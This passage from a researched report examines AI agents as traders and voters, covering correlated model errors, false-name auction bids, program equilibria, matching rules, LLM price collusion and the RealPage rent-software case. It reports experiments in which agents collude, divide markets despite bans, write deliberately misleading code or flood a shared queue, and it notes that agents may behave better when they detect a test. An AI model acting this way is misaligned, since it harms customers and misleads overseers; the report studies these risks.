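| **Easier questions** | 50% of the total; each agent is right 90% of the time | 80% of the total; each agent is right 75% of the time |
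| **Harder questions** | 50% of the total; each agent is right 30% of the time | 20% of the total; no agent is ever right |
| **Majority is right** | 50% | 80% |

The formula gives both groups about 2.6 effective voters. Yet the majority vote does much better than a single agent in Group B and worse in Group A, where it gets nearly all the harder questions wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the related result that the average correlation between pairs of models does not determine how often every model fails on the same question. That rate limits how accurate voting can be, because a vote cannot select a right answer that no model gave.

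### Do different models make different mistakes?

Using models from several companies helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a test in which nine models from seven families were given 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which now have successors. The nine models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so together they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges.

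The majority of the nine models was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. A majority of independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right on about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. On two further sets of questions, the majority did worse than the best single model.

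An answer counted as correct in this test if most of 100 people had chosen it. People disagreed about many of the pairs, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. People's errors were also correlated, but less so, and Kohli puts the effective number for human annotators at 5.8 on the same pairs.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 older models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the three wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If that pattern continues, models will make fewer errors as they improve, but more of them will share the errors that remain.

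Chen's measurements from June 2026 cover newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among 15 models on a mix of standard tests, the error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.46 between families. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. In a larger comparison, all 67 models from 21 providers failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, about two and a half times as many as a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. That ratio is uncertain because it is based on only 17 problems. Combining different models of similar quality still beat combining repeated answers from one model.

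Shared judgement also matters in markets, because it reduces the second chance that people rejected by one firm normally have at another. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interviewed the quarter of applicants their model ranked highest for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen LLM, around 20% got none. The 20% does not measure mistakes, since every firm should reject an unqualified applicant. But the same agreement leaves a wrongly rejected applicant with far fewer than 20 independent chances.

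### When every agent has the same idea

Agents that share a model may also make identical choices when no option is wrong. In one of Anthropic's August 2026 experiments, 30 agents began building a game at the same moment, and 18 of them named their working copy of the code "mvp-game-loop". Other agents wrote short fiction on any subject they liked, and several of them, in separate runs, called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". The simultaneous defections in Anthropic's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, described earlier, likewise happened because every agent had settled on the same strategy.

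In another experiment, the similarity brought a shared system close to a standstill. Agents had to submit computing jobs through a queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Such a program might have given its owner an advantage if the other agents had not been running one too.

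Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and will not all be Claude models. A shared model also does less harm when the differences that matter come from the principals. If 100 buyers each tell an agent the most they would pay for a used bicycle, the bids reflect 100 separate valuations even if every agent runs on the same model. Correlation is a greater danger when the agents must all estimate the same unknown fact, such as the value of a share or the reliability of a supplier.

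### One principal, many names

Markets and elections also need an accurate count of their participants. In *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002) studied bidders that pretend to be several people. Their main example uses the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, which extends the second-price auction to several goods. It allocates the goods to maximize their total value to the bidders, and each winner pays the value that the others lose because it took part. If every bidder uses one name, nobody can gain by misstating a value.

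| | Good A alone | Good B alone | Both goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bidder 1** | $7 | $7 | $14 |
| **Bidder 2** | $0 | $0 | $12 |

Bidder 1 wins both goods and pays $12, because that is what they would have been worth to bidder 2. Now suppose bidder 1 enters two agents under separate names, and each wins one good with a bid of $7. Without the first agent, bidder 2 would have won both goods, for a value of $12. With the first agent present, the other participants get a value of only $7, from the good the second agent wins. The first agent therefore pays the difference, $5. The second pays $5 for the same reason, so bidder 1 gets the same goods for $10.

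False names can also change who wins. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) gives an example in which one bidder values a pair of goods at $100 and another values the pair at $80. The second bidder should lose, but by using two names and bidding $80 for a different good under each, it wins both and pays $20 for each.

Yokoo and colleagues proved that no auction for combinations of goods can always give the goods to the bidders who value them most and also remove the incentive to bid under false names. They also found cases where the VCG auction is safe from this manipulation, such as the sale of many identical units when each further unit is worth no more to a buyer than the last. The risk arises when goods are worth more together than apart.

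Elections are more exposed to false names than markets are. Suppose one agent prefers A and two prefer B. The agent that prefers A can register two more names and win by three votes to two. Conitzer and Yokoo describe a rule for two options that removes this incentive. An option wins if every vote is for it, and otherwise a coin toss decides. An extra name gains nothing, because a single opposing vote already forces the coin toss. However, the rule also gives 100 agents who prefer A only a 50% chance of beating one that prefers B. No rule that resists false names can do better, in a sense that Conitzer made precise. With three or more options, the best such rule picks two of them at random and applies the same procedure.

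These results assume that extra names are free. According to Wagman and Conitzer's *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, a rule can almost always choose the majority's favourite in a large electorate if each extra vote costs something. The guarantee is much weaker when groups can share the cost.

AI agents make it easier to add extra participants. Conitzer and Yokoo noted in 2010 that tests designed to stop automated registration still let a person create several accounts by hand. The number of false names was then limited by that person's time. Anthropic points out that an operator can copy an agent at will. The copies need not look alike. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of manipulation on the scale of whole populations. They describe swarms with thousands of distinct personas that learn from feedback and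 blend into real discussions, whereas older networks of fake accounts repeated one script.

A group of copies is in effect a bloc, but unlike the members of most blocs, the copies share one principal and have no reason to betray one another. If 100 agents each have a different owner and one owner registers 65 more copies, that owner controls 66 of 165 agents, or 40%. By the earlier calculation, that is enough to control almost a third of randomly drawn five-member juries. "One vote each" still works if the system gives votes to principals rather than agents and can check who the principals are.

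### Whose preference does a vote or purchase express?

Economists usually treat a purchase as evidence of what the buyer wants, and voting theory starts from each voter's own ranking. An AI agent's ranking comes partly from its principal, partly from the wording of its prompt and partly from its training. In Anthropic's experiment, three copies of a model fought over a codebase, and each favoured a different programming language only because its prompt had assigned it one. How they settled the dispute is therefore weak evidence of what their three principals would have accepted.

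Sellers can also mistake an agent's habits for its customer's taste. The shopping agents in Bansal and colleagues' simulated marketplace usually took the first offer, so a restaurant that studied their purchases would learn little about what its customers like to eat. If thousands of buyers use the same model, its tendency to take early offers will look like strong demand for whatever the fastest sellers provide.

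The comparison with human traders holds best when a user states a preference and the agent only carries it out. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gives the example of eBay's bidding agents, which follow their users' instructions on how to bid. Such a bid expresses the user's wishes about as well as one placed by hand. But if 100 members of an online organisation tell their agents to vote for whatever seems sensible, and all the agents run on one model, the count may mostly reflect that model's leaning.

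Voting theory assumes that each voter has fixed boundaries, but it is unclear whether an AI agent has a stable view of what counts as itself. *When Models Identify as a Swarm*, a forum post, relays research by Douglas and colleagues which found that LLMs can identify with their weights (the numbers that define the model), a single running copy, a persona or a whole model family. According to the post, even an unrelated conversation can shift this identification, and the identification affects how the models behave. An agent that saw a rival agent as part of itself might concede more than its principal would like.

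### Traders with nothing to lose

Reputation restrains human traders because they have to live with what others remember about them. Anthropic writes that agents enter the market with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to". An operator can reset an agent or replace it with a copy under a new name, and the principal bears any loss.

Suppose a seller's agent can earn $50 with a false description and buyers catch it half the time. If the only penalty is a ban and a new account costs $1, the expected cost of lying is 50 cents. If the principal must pay a $200 fine, the expected cost is $100, and lying no longer pays. The agent has nothing to lose in either case, so deterrence depends on whether the market can penalize its principal.

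Disposable names also make new tricks possible. In another of Conitzer and Yokoo's auctions, one bidder offers $100 for goods A and B together, and another offers $40 for A. A third bidder wants only B, which is worth $20 to it, so an honest bid would lose. Instead, it bids $100 for A under one name and $60 for B under another, and both bids win. The VCG rule charges the first name $40 and the second nothing, because the second bid leaves the other participants no worse off. The bidder then abandons the first name without paying and keeps B for free.

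Resetting agents is not always bad for customers. Cahyono's pairs of code reviewers stopped colluding completely once he removed their reward and wiped both agents' memories. LLM agents may also behave as if they had something to lose when they are threatened in a prompt. In Agrawal and colleagues' double auction, threatening to "decommission" sellers was enough to raise prices. Such a threat is a weak substitute for reputation because it comes from whoever writes the prompt, and in that experiment the writer wanted higher prices.

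Making principals responsible restores much of the usual incentive if they can tell how their agents behave, but this is hard to do. Participants in Anthropic's Project Deal did not seem to notice that a weaker agent had cost them money, and an honest principal may know even less about the false claims its agent made to get a good price.

### Promises that a rival can read

In one respect, software agents may be better placed than people. A person who promises to cooperate cannot prove it, but a program can show its code. Consider again the one-round pricing game, in which two sellers earn 10 each if both charge high and 6 each if both charge low, and a seller that undercuts earns 14 while its rival earns 2. Suppose each seller must submit a program that sets its price, and each program can read the other before it decides. Tennenholtz proposed a program that works as follows:

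- If the other program's text is identical to this one, charge high.
- Otherwise, charge low.

If both sellers submit this program, the texts match and each seller earns 10. If one seller submits anything else, the other's program charges low, and the deviating seller earns at most 6. Neither can gain by changing its program, so the pair is a program equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. The sellers cooperate in a single round, with no court to enforce an agreement and no past or future dealings with each other.

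Tennenholtz also proved a general version. A player's threat point is the highest payoff it can secure when all the others try to keep that payoff low. In the pricing game it is 6, because a rival can hold a seller to that amount by charging the low price. Any combination of strategies that gives every player at least its threat point can be the outcome of a program equilibrium. The programs punish whichever player submitted a different text. Theorists already had similar results for repeated games, where punishment comes in later rounds. Programs that read each other's code can punish in the same round, so the result doesn't depend on how much players value future payoffs.

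For the sellers' customers, this would be a self-enforcing cartel. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists commitments among its risk factors because agents may lose mutual gains if they cannot make them, and may use them for malicious purposes if they can. People can also make some conditional commitments, such as contracts, which bind each side on condition that they bind the other. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* also cites research on shops that promise to match any competitor's price. Undercutting such a shop wins no customers, so the promise can make the monopoly price every seller's best choice.

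With Tennenholtz's program, a single extra space in one text makes both sellers charge low. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call his equilibria "very brittle" and study programs that run their opponents' code instead of comparing texts. One such program, from Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise does what the opponent does against it.

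Suppose the small probability is 10%. When two such programs meet, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on. At each level there is a 10% chance that the program cooperates without simulating further, which ends the chain after ten levels on average. Every level above copies that choice, so both programs cooperate, even if their programmers wrote them differently. Against a seller that always charges the low price, the program charges the high price only 10% of the time. That seller earns 0.1 × 14 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.8 on average, less than the 10 it would earn by cooperating.

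Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) caution in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that even single games between programs that read each other's code have counterintuitive and poorly understood outcomes. They also found programs that give others a reason to cooperate without becoming exploitable.

LLM agents can read and write code, so researchers can now test the idea. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first checked whether models understand strategic programs. Each of 12 models read 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the programs' names, and 84% when they also replaced every name inside the code with meaningless text.

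Pairs of agents running on Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. After every ten-round match, each agent could read its rival's last program and write a new one. One prompt told the agent only to maximise its payoff, another also told it to avoid deception, and a third told it to deceive where useful. The prompts produced clearly different programs from the same model. The agents told to deceive tried hardest to exploit their rivals, and only they regularly wrote code meant to mislead, but they did not earn substantially more than their opponents.

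Programs inspected each other's code most in the first match and much less later. Agents instead rewrote their programs in response to what the rival had done, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they settled on simple strategies that return cooperation for cooperation. The experiment shows that an LLM can use a rival's code. But each match lasted ten rounds, so programs could use ordinary reciprocity throughout, and the result is weak evidence that LLM agents would reach the one-round cooperation Tennenholtz described.

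Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the payoffs to simulate a population in which successful types of agent multiply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of agents told to avoid deception was stable, and so was a population of agents told to deceive. In a more complex coin-collecting game, agents told only to maximise their payoff took over from any starting mix.

In these tests, the agents' short Python programs made the moves. An LLM is much harder to read than such a program, because nobody can predict its choice by inspecting its billions of parameters, and the same model behaves differently under another prompt. An agent that wants others to believe its promise would have to hand the decision to a small program and prove that this is the program that will run. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that their assumption of perfect transparency may overstate what agents could see outside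 an experiment.

### The case for keeping the comparison

Some results about markets and elections follow from the rules alone, so replacing people with AI agents changes little. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem concerns the rule that turns ballots into a winner, so it applies whether the rankings come from citizens, agents or a random process. In Gode and Sunder's double auction, traders that bid at random still reached high efficiency.

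Human institutions also work despite participants who don't meet the theory's assumptions. People's judgements are correlated, shops make price-matching promises, and bidders used false names before they had AI agents. Anthropic argues that markets, courts and peer review change the incentives around communication so that misplaced trust comes to light, without making individuals better judges of truth. On this view, agents' lack of such institutions is a reason to build them. A small charge per request, for example, would probably have helped with the flooded job queue. At one cent each, 2.4 million requests would have cost the agents' principals $24,000.

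Some evidence also suggests that agents can divide work among themselves without central direction, one of the main attractions of a market. Anthropic asked 45 agents to find security flaws in 15 software projects and gave them a shared forum. The agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. With Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents that worked separately on assigned parts of the code found 21 using 6.5 million. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets. The two methods were about equally efficient within the parts that the separate agents had searched, so the advantage came largely from freedom to search elsewhere. All 45 agents also had the same goal, so the test provides little evidence about how rivals would behave.

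Some researchers propose deliberately building markets for agents. *GHIssueMarket* (2024) describes a simulated environment in which coding agents auction software tasks to one another and pay in small amounts of cryptocurrency. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) considers a wider "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade. Its central idea is permeability, or how much events inside the sandbox affect the human economy and vice versa. A fully sealed sandbox would be of no use to outsiders, but a very permeable one could spread a crash to the human economy. The paper argues that because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, designers must put safeguards in place beforehand instead of relying on people to step in.

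Rules of this kind can satisfy some of the missing assumptions more easily than others. A sandbox could require every agent to name its owner, post a deposit and settle its trades through software that enforces them. These requirements would largely provide secure identities, something to lose and enforceable contracts. They would not give the agents independent judgement, which depends on the models their owners choose, and Chen's results suggest that even a wide range of models would share some blind spots. It would also be impossible to tell from a bid alone whether it reflects what the owner wants or only how the model tends to behave.

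## Which rules make manipulation harder?

Market designers can choose rules under which agents gain nothing by lying, or they can watch for misconduct and punish it. The first approach works in many auctions and matching problems. It doesn't apply to sellers that set their own prices, because they don't report anything that could be true or false, so competition between them depends on monitoring and the law.

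### When an honest bid is the best bid

The winner of a second-price auction pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an item is worth $100 to one bidder. The table shows what that bidder gains from three possible bids.

| Highest rival bid | Bid $70 | Bid $100 | Bid $120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$60** | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| **$80** | $0 | $20 | $20 |
| **$110** | $0 | $0 | −$10 |

The honest bid of $100 is never worse than the other two. The bidder's own bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays, so bidding low can only make it miss a profitable purchase, and bidding high can only make it win at a loss. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies to voters who may rank the outcomes in any order, while this bidder cares only about what it gets and pays.

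The guarantee protects against one bidder acting alone, but not against a group. Suppose three bidders value an item at $100, $80 and $50. If all bid honestly, the first wins and pays $80. If the second agrees to stay out, the first pays only $50, and the two can share the $30 they save. The second-price rule helps them keep this agreement, because the second bidder could win only by bidding more than $100 and paying $100 for an item it values at $80. In a first-price auction, the first bidder would want to bid about $51, so the second could break the agreement by bidding $55 and gain $25.

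A dishonest seller can also exploit the rule by looking at the bids and adding a fake one of $99. Bidders can cheat too, for example by using several names in an auction of several goods or by giving their own learning agents a false value.

### Deferred acceptance

Some markets, such as those that match pupils with schools, have no price to adjust. In 1962, Gale and Shapley proposed a procedure for these markets called deferred acceptance. Each applicant applies to its first choice. Each school or firm holds the applicant it likes best and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice. It can drop that applicant if one it prefers applies later, and no match is final until the applications stop.

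Suppose three agents, P, Q and R, are looking for work at three firms with one job each.

| Agent | Ranking of firms | Firm | Ranking of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **P** | X, Y, Z | **X** | P, Q, R |
| **Q** | X, Y, Z | **Y** | Q, R, P |
| **R** | Y, X, Z | **Z** | P, Q, R |

Agents P and Q apply to firm X, and agent R applies to firm Y. X provisionally accepts P and rejects Q. Q then applies to Y, which prefers Q to R and so drops R. R applies to X, is rejected, and ends up with firm Z. The result is stable, meaning that no agent and firm would both prefer each other to the partners they got.

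Q lost nothing by applying to X first, because Y had accepted R only provisionally. The Boston mechanism, which Boston's schools once used, makes every acceptance final. Under that rule, Y would already have taken R by the time Q applied, and Q would end up with Z. Q could get Y instead by falsely ranking it first.

Deferred acceptance makes honesty the best strategy only for the side that applies. Suppose applicant P prefers X, applicant Q prefers Y, X prefers Q and Y prefers P. If everyone is honest, P gets X and Q gets Y. But if X falsely rejects P as unqualified, P applies to Y, Y drops Q, and Q applies to X, so X ends up with the applicant it prefers. Roth proved that no rule can always produce stable matches and also make honesty the best strategy for everyone on both sides.

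### Do LLM agents tell the truth when it pays?

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested whether LLM agents report their true rankings. Each market had five applicants and five recipients, which the prompt described as job seekers and companies, students and high schools, or parents and nurseries. The agents ran on GPT-5.2, with its reasoning turned off, or Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers ran 100 markets for each combination of model, description, matching rule and set of preferences. They told every agent all the others' preferences, which made lying as easy as possible.

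The table shows how often applicants submitted their exact true ranking. Under the random-order rule, applicants take turns choosing from what is left. Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance ignores some applications that displaced another applicant without helping the applicant that made them.

| Rule | Honesty always best for applicants? | LLM agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Random order** | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
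| **Deferred acceptance** | Yes | 95% | about 55% |
| **Efficiency-adjusted version** | No | 87% | about 70% |

The figures for people come from earlier experiments. For both versions of deferred acceptance, the LLM agents received the same instructions as the people, and the table compares results for matching preferences. The figures for the random-order rule are only roughly comparable.

LLM agents were more honest than people under all three rules, and most honest under the rule where honesty was always the best strategy. They lied often under the Boston mechanism, and the liars generally got better matches. Lying under the efficiency-adjusted rule often hurt the liar, and Hoshino and colleagues could not tell whether the agents had misunderstood the procedure or tried to be too clever.

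Top trading cycles is an exception to the pattern. Under this rule, each applicant points to its favourite recipient, each recipient points to its favourite applicant, and applicants in a closed loop get the recipients they pointed to. Honesty is always best for applicants, yet Gemini agents were honest only about 70% to 90% of the time in most settings. Agents can therefore be dishonest even under a rule that rewards honesty if they find the procedure hard to follow.

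Some agents named the rule or its best strategy even though the prompt did not, so they were probably drawing on textbook knowledge. They could not rely on such knowledge for a newly invented rule. The prompt's wording also mattered, since GPT-5.2 was less honest when the prompt described a job market.

Deferred acceptance also produced better matches than conversation. In every setting, at least 86% of its matches were stable, compared with at most 60% when the program paired agents at random to negotiate. Agents that could choose whom to approach did better than randomly paired ones, and in three settings almost all of their matches were stable, but their results varied widely.

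### Written bans and enforced rules

*Institutional AI* tested Lin and colleagues' two-good market with no rules, with a written ban on collusion and market division in the firms' prompts, and with enforced rules. Under the enforced rules, a program monitored each firm's output and published the rules and penalties. It could warn a firm, then fine it 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspend it from the market. Firms that stopped dividing the market could earn credits that reduced their fines. The study ran each condition 90 times, with six combinations of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

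| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Runs with severe market division** | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| **Runs with strong or severe division** | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| **Average combined profit** | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made no reliable difference, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents divided the market more with the ban than without it. Enforcement reduced market division in all six combinations of models, but it was needed in 81 of the 90 runs, with 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

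The theory behind the fines is a simple comparison. A fine deters a firm that cares only about profit if

chance of a fine × size of the fine ≥ extra profit from colluding

In Lin and colleagues' market, each firm earns 1,800 a round under full collusion, about 356 more than under competition. A 35% fine takes 630, so it cancels the gain from collusion only if it is imposed after at least 57% of the rounds in which firms collude. A 100% fine needs to be imposed after only 20% of them.

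The size of the effect is harder to interpret than it appears from the table. The program penalised firms for specialising and for dominating the sale of a good, and the researchers used the same two measures to grade collusion, so agents could improve their grade by staying just below the limits. A firm could meet one condition for relief from a fine with about 77% of the sales of a good, compared with about 64% at the Nash equilibrium. Fines account for part of the drop in profit, so the drop does not show how much buyers gained. The agents also read a notice about their status and possible penalties every round. A test with the same notices but no fines would show how much the fines themselves mattered.

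Garra tested three remedies in a pricing market with two DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers. The first was a short warning in the prompt that a regulator was monitoring the market and might impose penalties. The second was a hidden penalty that reduced the profits of sellers that overcharged. The third was an extra seller that chose random prices close to the competitive price for two sellers. Garra ran each remedy seven times with Fish and colleagues' profit prompt and seven times with their undercutting prompt. The index in the table is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price.

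| Remedy | Average price, profit prompt | Index, profit prompt | Index, undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 1.73 | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| **Warning** | 1.58 | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| **Hidden penalty** | 1.51 | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| **Random third seller** | 1.33 | −0.37 | −0.57 |

With the profit prompt, the warning that the authorities were watching prices removed more than half of the overcharge, but six of the seven runs still ended above the competitive price. With the undercutting prompt, average prices were slightly higher with the warning than without it. Seven runs are too few to tell whether this was chance, but the warning may have led sellers that were already undercutting to raise their prices.

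The penalty grew with how long prices stayed high, how far they exceeded the competitive price and how many units the seller sold. If both sellers charge the monopoly price in a market of 100 potential customers, each earns about 34 a period before the penalty. Under Garra's formula, the penalty eventually reaches about 16, leaving each seller with 17 or so, less than the 22 each would earn by charging the competitive price. The agents never saw the formula, only their reduced profits. In the later periods of the runs with the profit prompt, the penalty averaged only 4.7% of profits because prices had already fallen.

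A real regulator would find this penalty hard to copy because the formula depends on the competitive price. Garra calculated that price from a known cost and a known demand formula. If a seller's costs rose and the regulator did not notice, the penalty formula would count an ordinary price increase as an overcharge.

The random seller lowered prices the most, to below the new competitive level for the two LLM sellers. But somebody would have to run a real business to provide this competition, and charge the right prices. The research on collusion without threats showed that a seller with a different random pricing rule can keep its rival's price high.

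In both studies, penalties worked better than instructions. When software enforces the rules, its effectiveness also depends on who controls it. *Institutional AI* used a fixed program to detect violations. If a jury of agents did this instead, a dishonest bloc could take control of it.

### The missing agreement

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. In a concerted practice, firms knowingly cooperate instead of facing the risks of competition, but without reaching an agreement. A firm that watches its rivals' public prices and decides independently how to respond normally breaks neither law. Tacit collusion by software can therefore be legal even when prices are as high as a cartel would set them.

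The UK has a similar prohibition, which the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (March 2026) explains how the regulator views different uses of pricing software. Firms that agree to fix prices and use software to do it clearly break the law. The CMA gives the example of two online poster sellers that agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used pricing software to carry out the agreement. Firms can also break the law by passing confidential information through a shared software provider, even if they never contact each other.

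Software that predictably follows a rival's price increases and punishes its price cuts is a harder case. The prohibition applies only if this behaviour amounts to an agreement or a concerted practice. But the CMA can open a market investigation, which may let it fix a competition problem without proving that the firms reached an understanding. This power could be useful against autonomous agents, which the CMA thinks could in theory learn to coordinate without human instruction.

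The CMA advises firms to audit their pricing tools, test how different prompts affect them and consider writing explicit bans on collusion into the prompts. The results in *Institutional AI* are a reason not to rely on such bans. The CMA's other powers give firms stronger incentives to avoid collusion. It can fine a firm up to 10% of its annual turnover, and it offers rewards of up to £250,000 for information about cartels. It now also offers leniency to firms that report exchanging sensitive information through a shared algorithm.

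### RealPage and shared rent software

The best-known US case concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. A 2022 ProPublica investigation drew attention to the software, and the Department of Justice sued the company in August 2024. According to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), competing landlords gave RealPage private data about applications, leases and renewals, which the software used to recommend rents to all of them. The software also had rules, known as guardrails, that tended to push rents up.

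The government alleged that the landlords had agreed to share private data and to use software designed to align their prices. It did not need to argue that the algorithms had colluded on their own, because the landlords had signed contracts with RealPage.

In a November 2025 settlement, RealPage agreed to stop using competing landlords' private data when recommending rents, with narrow exceptions. It may still train its models on private data that are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation, and any limit on price changes must apply equally to increases and decreases. A monitor will check compliance for three years.

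RealPage paid the federal government no damages and admitted no wrongdoing (Fortune, 2025). A group that favours stronger enforcement criticised the deal, but the government told the court that the deal fully resolved the problem, according to Perlman's *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (2026). The court approved the settlement in May 2026, although MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) describes the approval as final in its headline and preliminary in its summary. The landlord Willow Bridge also agreed to settle, without a trial or an admission, in the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026).

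Renters had brought their own lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. In October 2026, a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, 2026). According to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the defendants deny wrongdoing and the court did not decide who was right.

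These settlements therefore give little guidance on software that learns to avoid price cuts without sharing private data. The sellers in Fish and colleagues' experiment had no private data about each other, so the restrictions on RealPage's data would not have affected them.

Two states went further in October 2025. New York barred landlords from setting rents with software that pools data from several landlords and recommends rents or lease terms. California banned using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing another business to adopt such an algorithm's prices. California's law took effect in January 2026. Because it still requires an agreement or coercion, it probably does not cover agents that independently learn to charge high prices.

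### Testing agents before and after use

Some proposals would make firms test pricing agents before using them. In *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* (Jain and Kiran, 2025), two software engineers argue that firms should disclose their agents' prompts and test the agents in simulated markets with differently worded prompts. They tested two Gemini agents in a two-good Cournot market. The agents divided the market completely after two rounds when the prompt was about efficiency, but only partly after five when it was about dominating the competition. One short test of each prompt is weak evidence, but Fish and colleagues' much larger experiment also found that harmless-looking wording can raise prices.

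A regulator could turn such tests into a certificate that an agent needs before it may set prices. The certificate would have to cover the prompt and the data as well as the model, because all three affect prices. It would need to be renewed often, because a new version of a model can behave very differently, as Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 did in Andon Labs' tests. An agent that recognises the test might also behave better than it would in a real market. Publishing prompts or code is risky too, because programs that can read one another can sustain high prices even in a single round. Firms could avoid this risk by disclosing them only to the regulator.

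Auditing agents after deployment avoids the artificial setting, but regulators may mistake ordinary competition for collusion. Suppose a petrol station cuts its price by five cents and its neighbour matches the cut an hour later. The neighbour might be punishing the cut or trying to keep its customers. If both prices later climb back together, that looks more like collusion, but a rise in the wholesale price would have the same effect. One warning sign in *Institutional AI* was several firms changing their output in the same direction at once, which a change in costs could also cause.

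Even a fairly accurate audit could flag many innocent firms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pricing programs collude, and an audit catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the others. The audit would flag 45 colluding programs and 95 innocent ones. Regulators could use such an audit to decide whom to investigate, but not whom to fine. The same caution applies to the swap-regret test described earlier.

### Limiting data and holding firms responsible

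Limits on data sharing are easier to enforce because investigators can check what data a program receives. These limits would not stop agents from using public prices, which were enough to support high prices in many experiments. Hiding those prices would weaken collusion in some markets, but would also make the cheapest seller harder for customers to find.

Another approach is to hold firms responsible for what their agents do. The practical argument for this is strong, because the firm chooses the model, writes the prompt and decides what data the agent sees. Software providers may share the responsibility. The CMA warns that a pricing consultant can be liable for giving rivals recommendations based on each other's confidential information.

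The difficult case is a firm that wrote a neutral prompt, tested its agent and still ended up charging high prices. If the law punished every such outcome, firms might avoid useful software or stop responding to rivals' prices. Jain and Kiran propose a safe harbour, a legal protection for firms that make their decisions independently. But a protected firm's customers could still be paying the high price. A market investigation might then be more suitable than a fine, because regulators can use it to change how the market works without finding that anyone broke the law.
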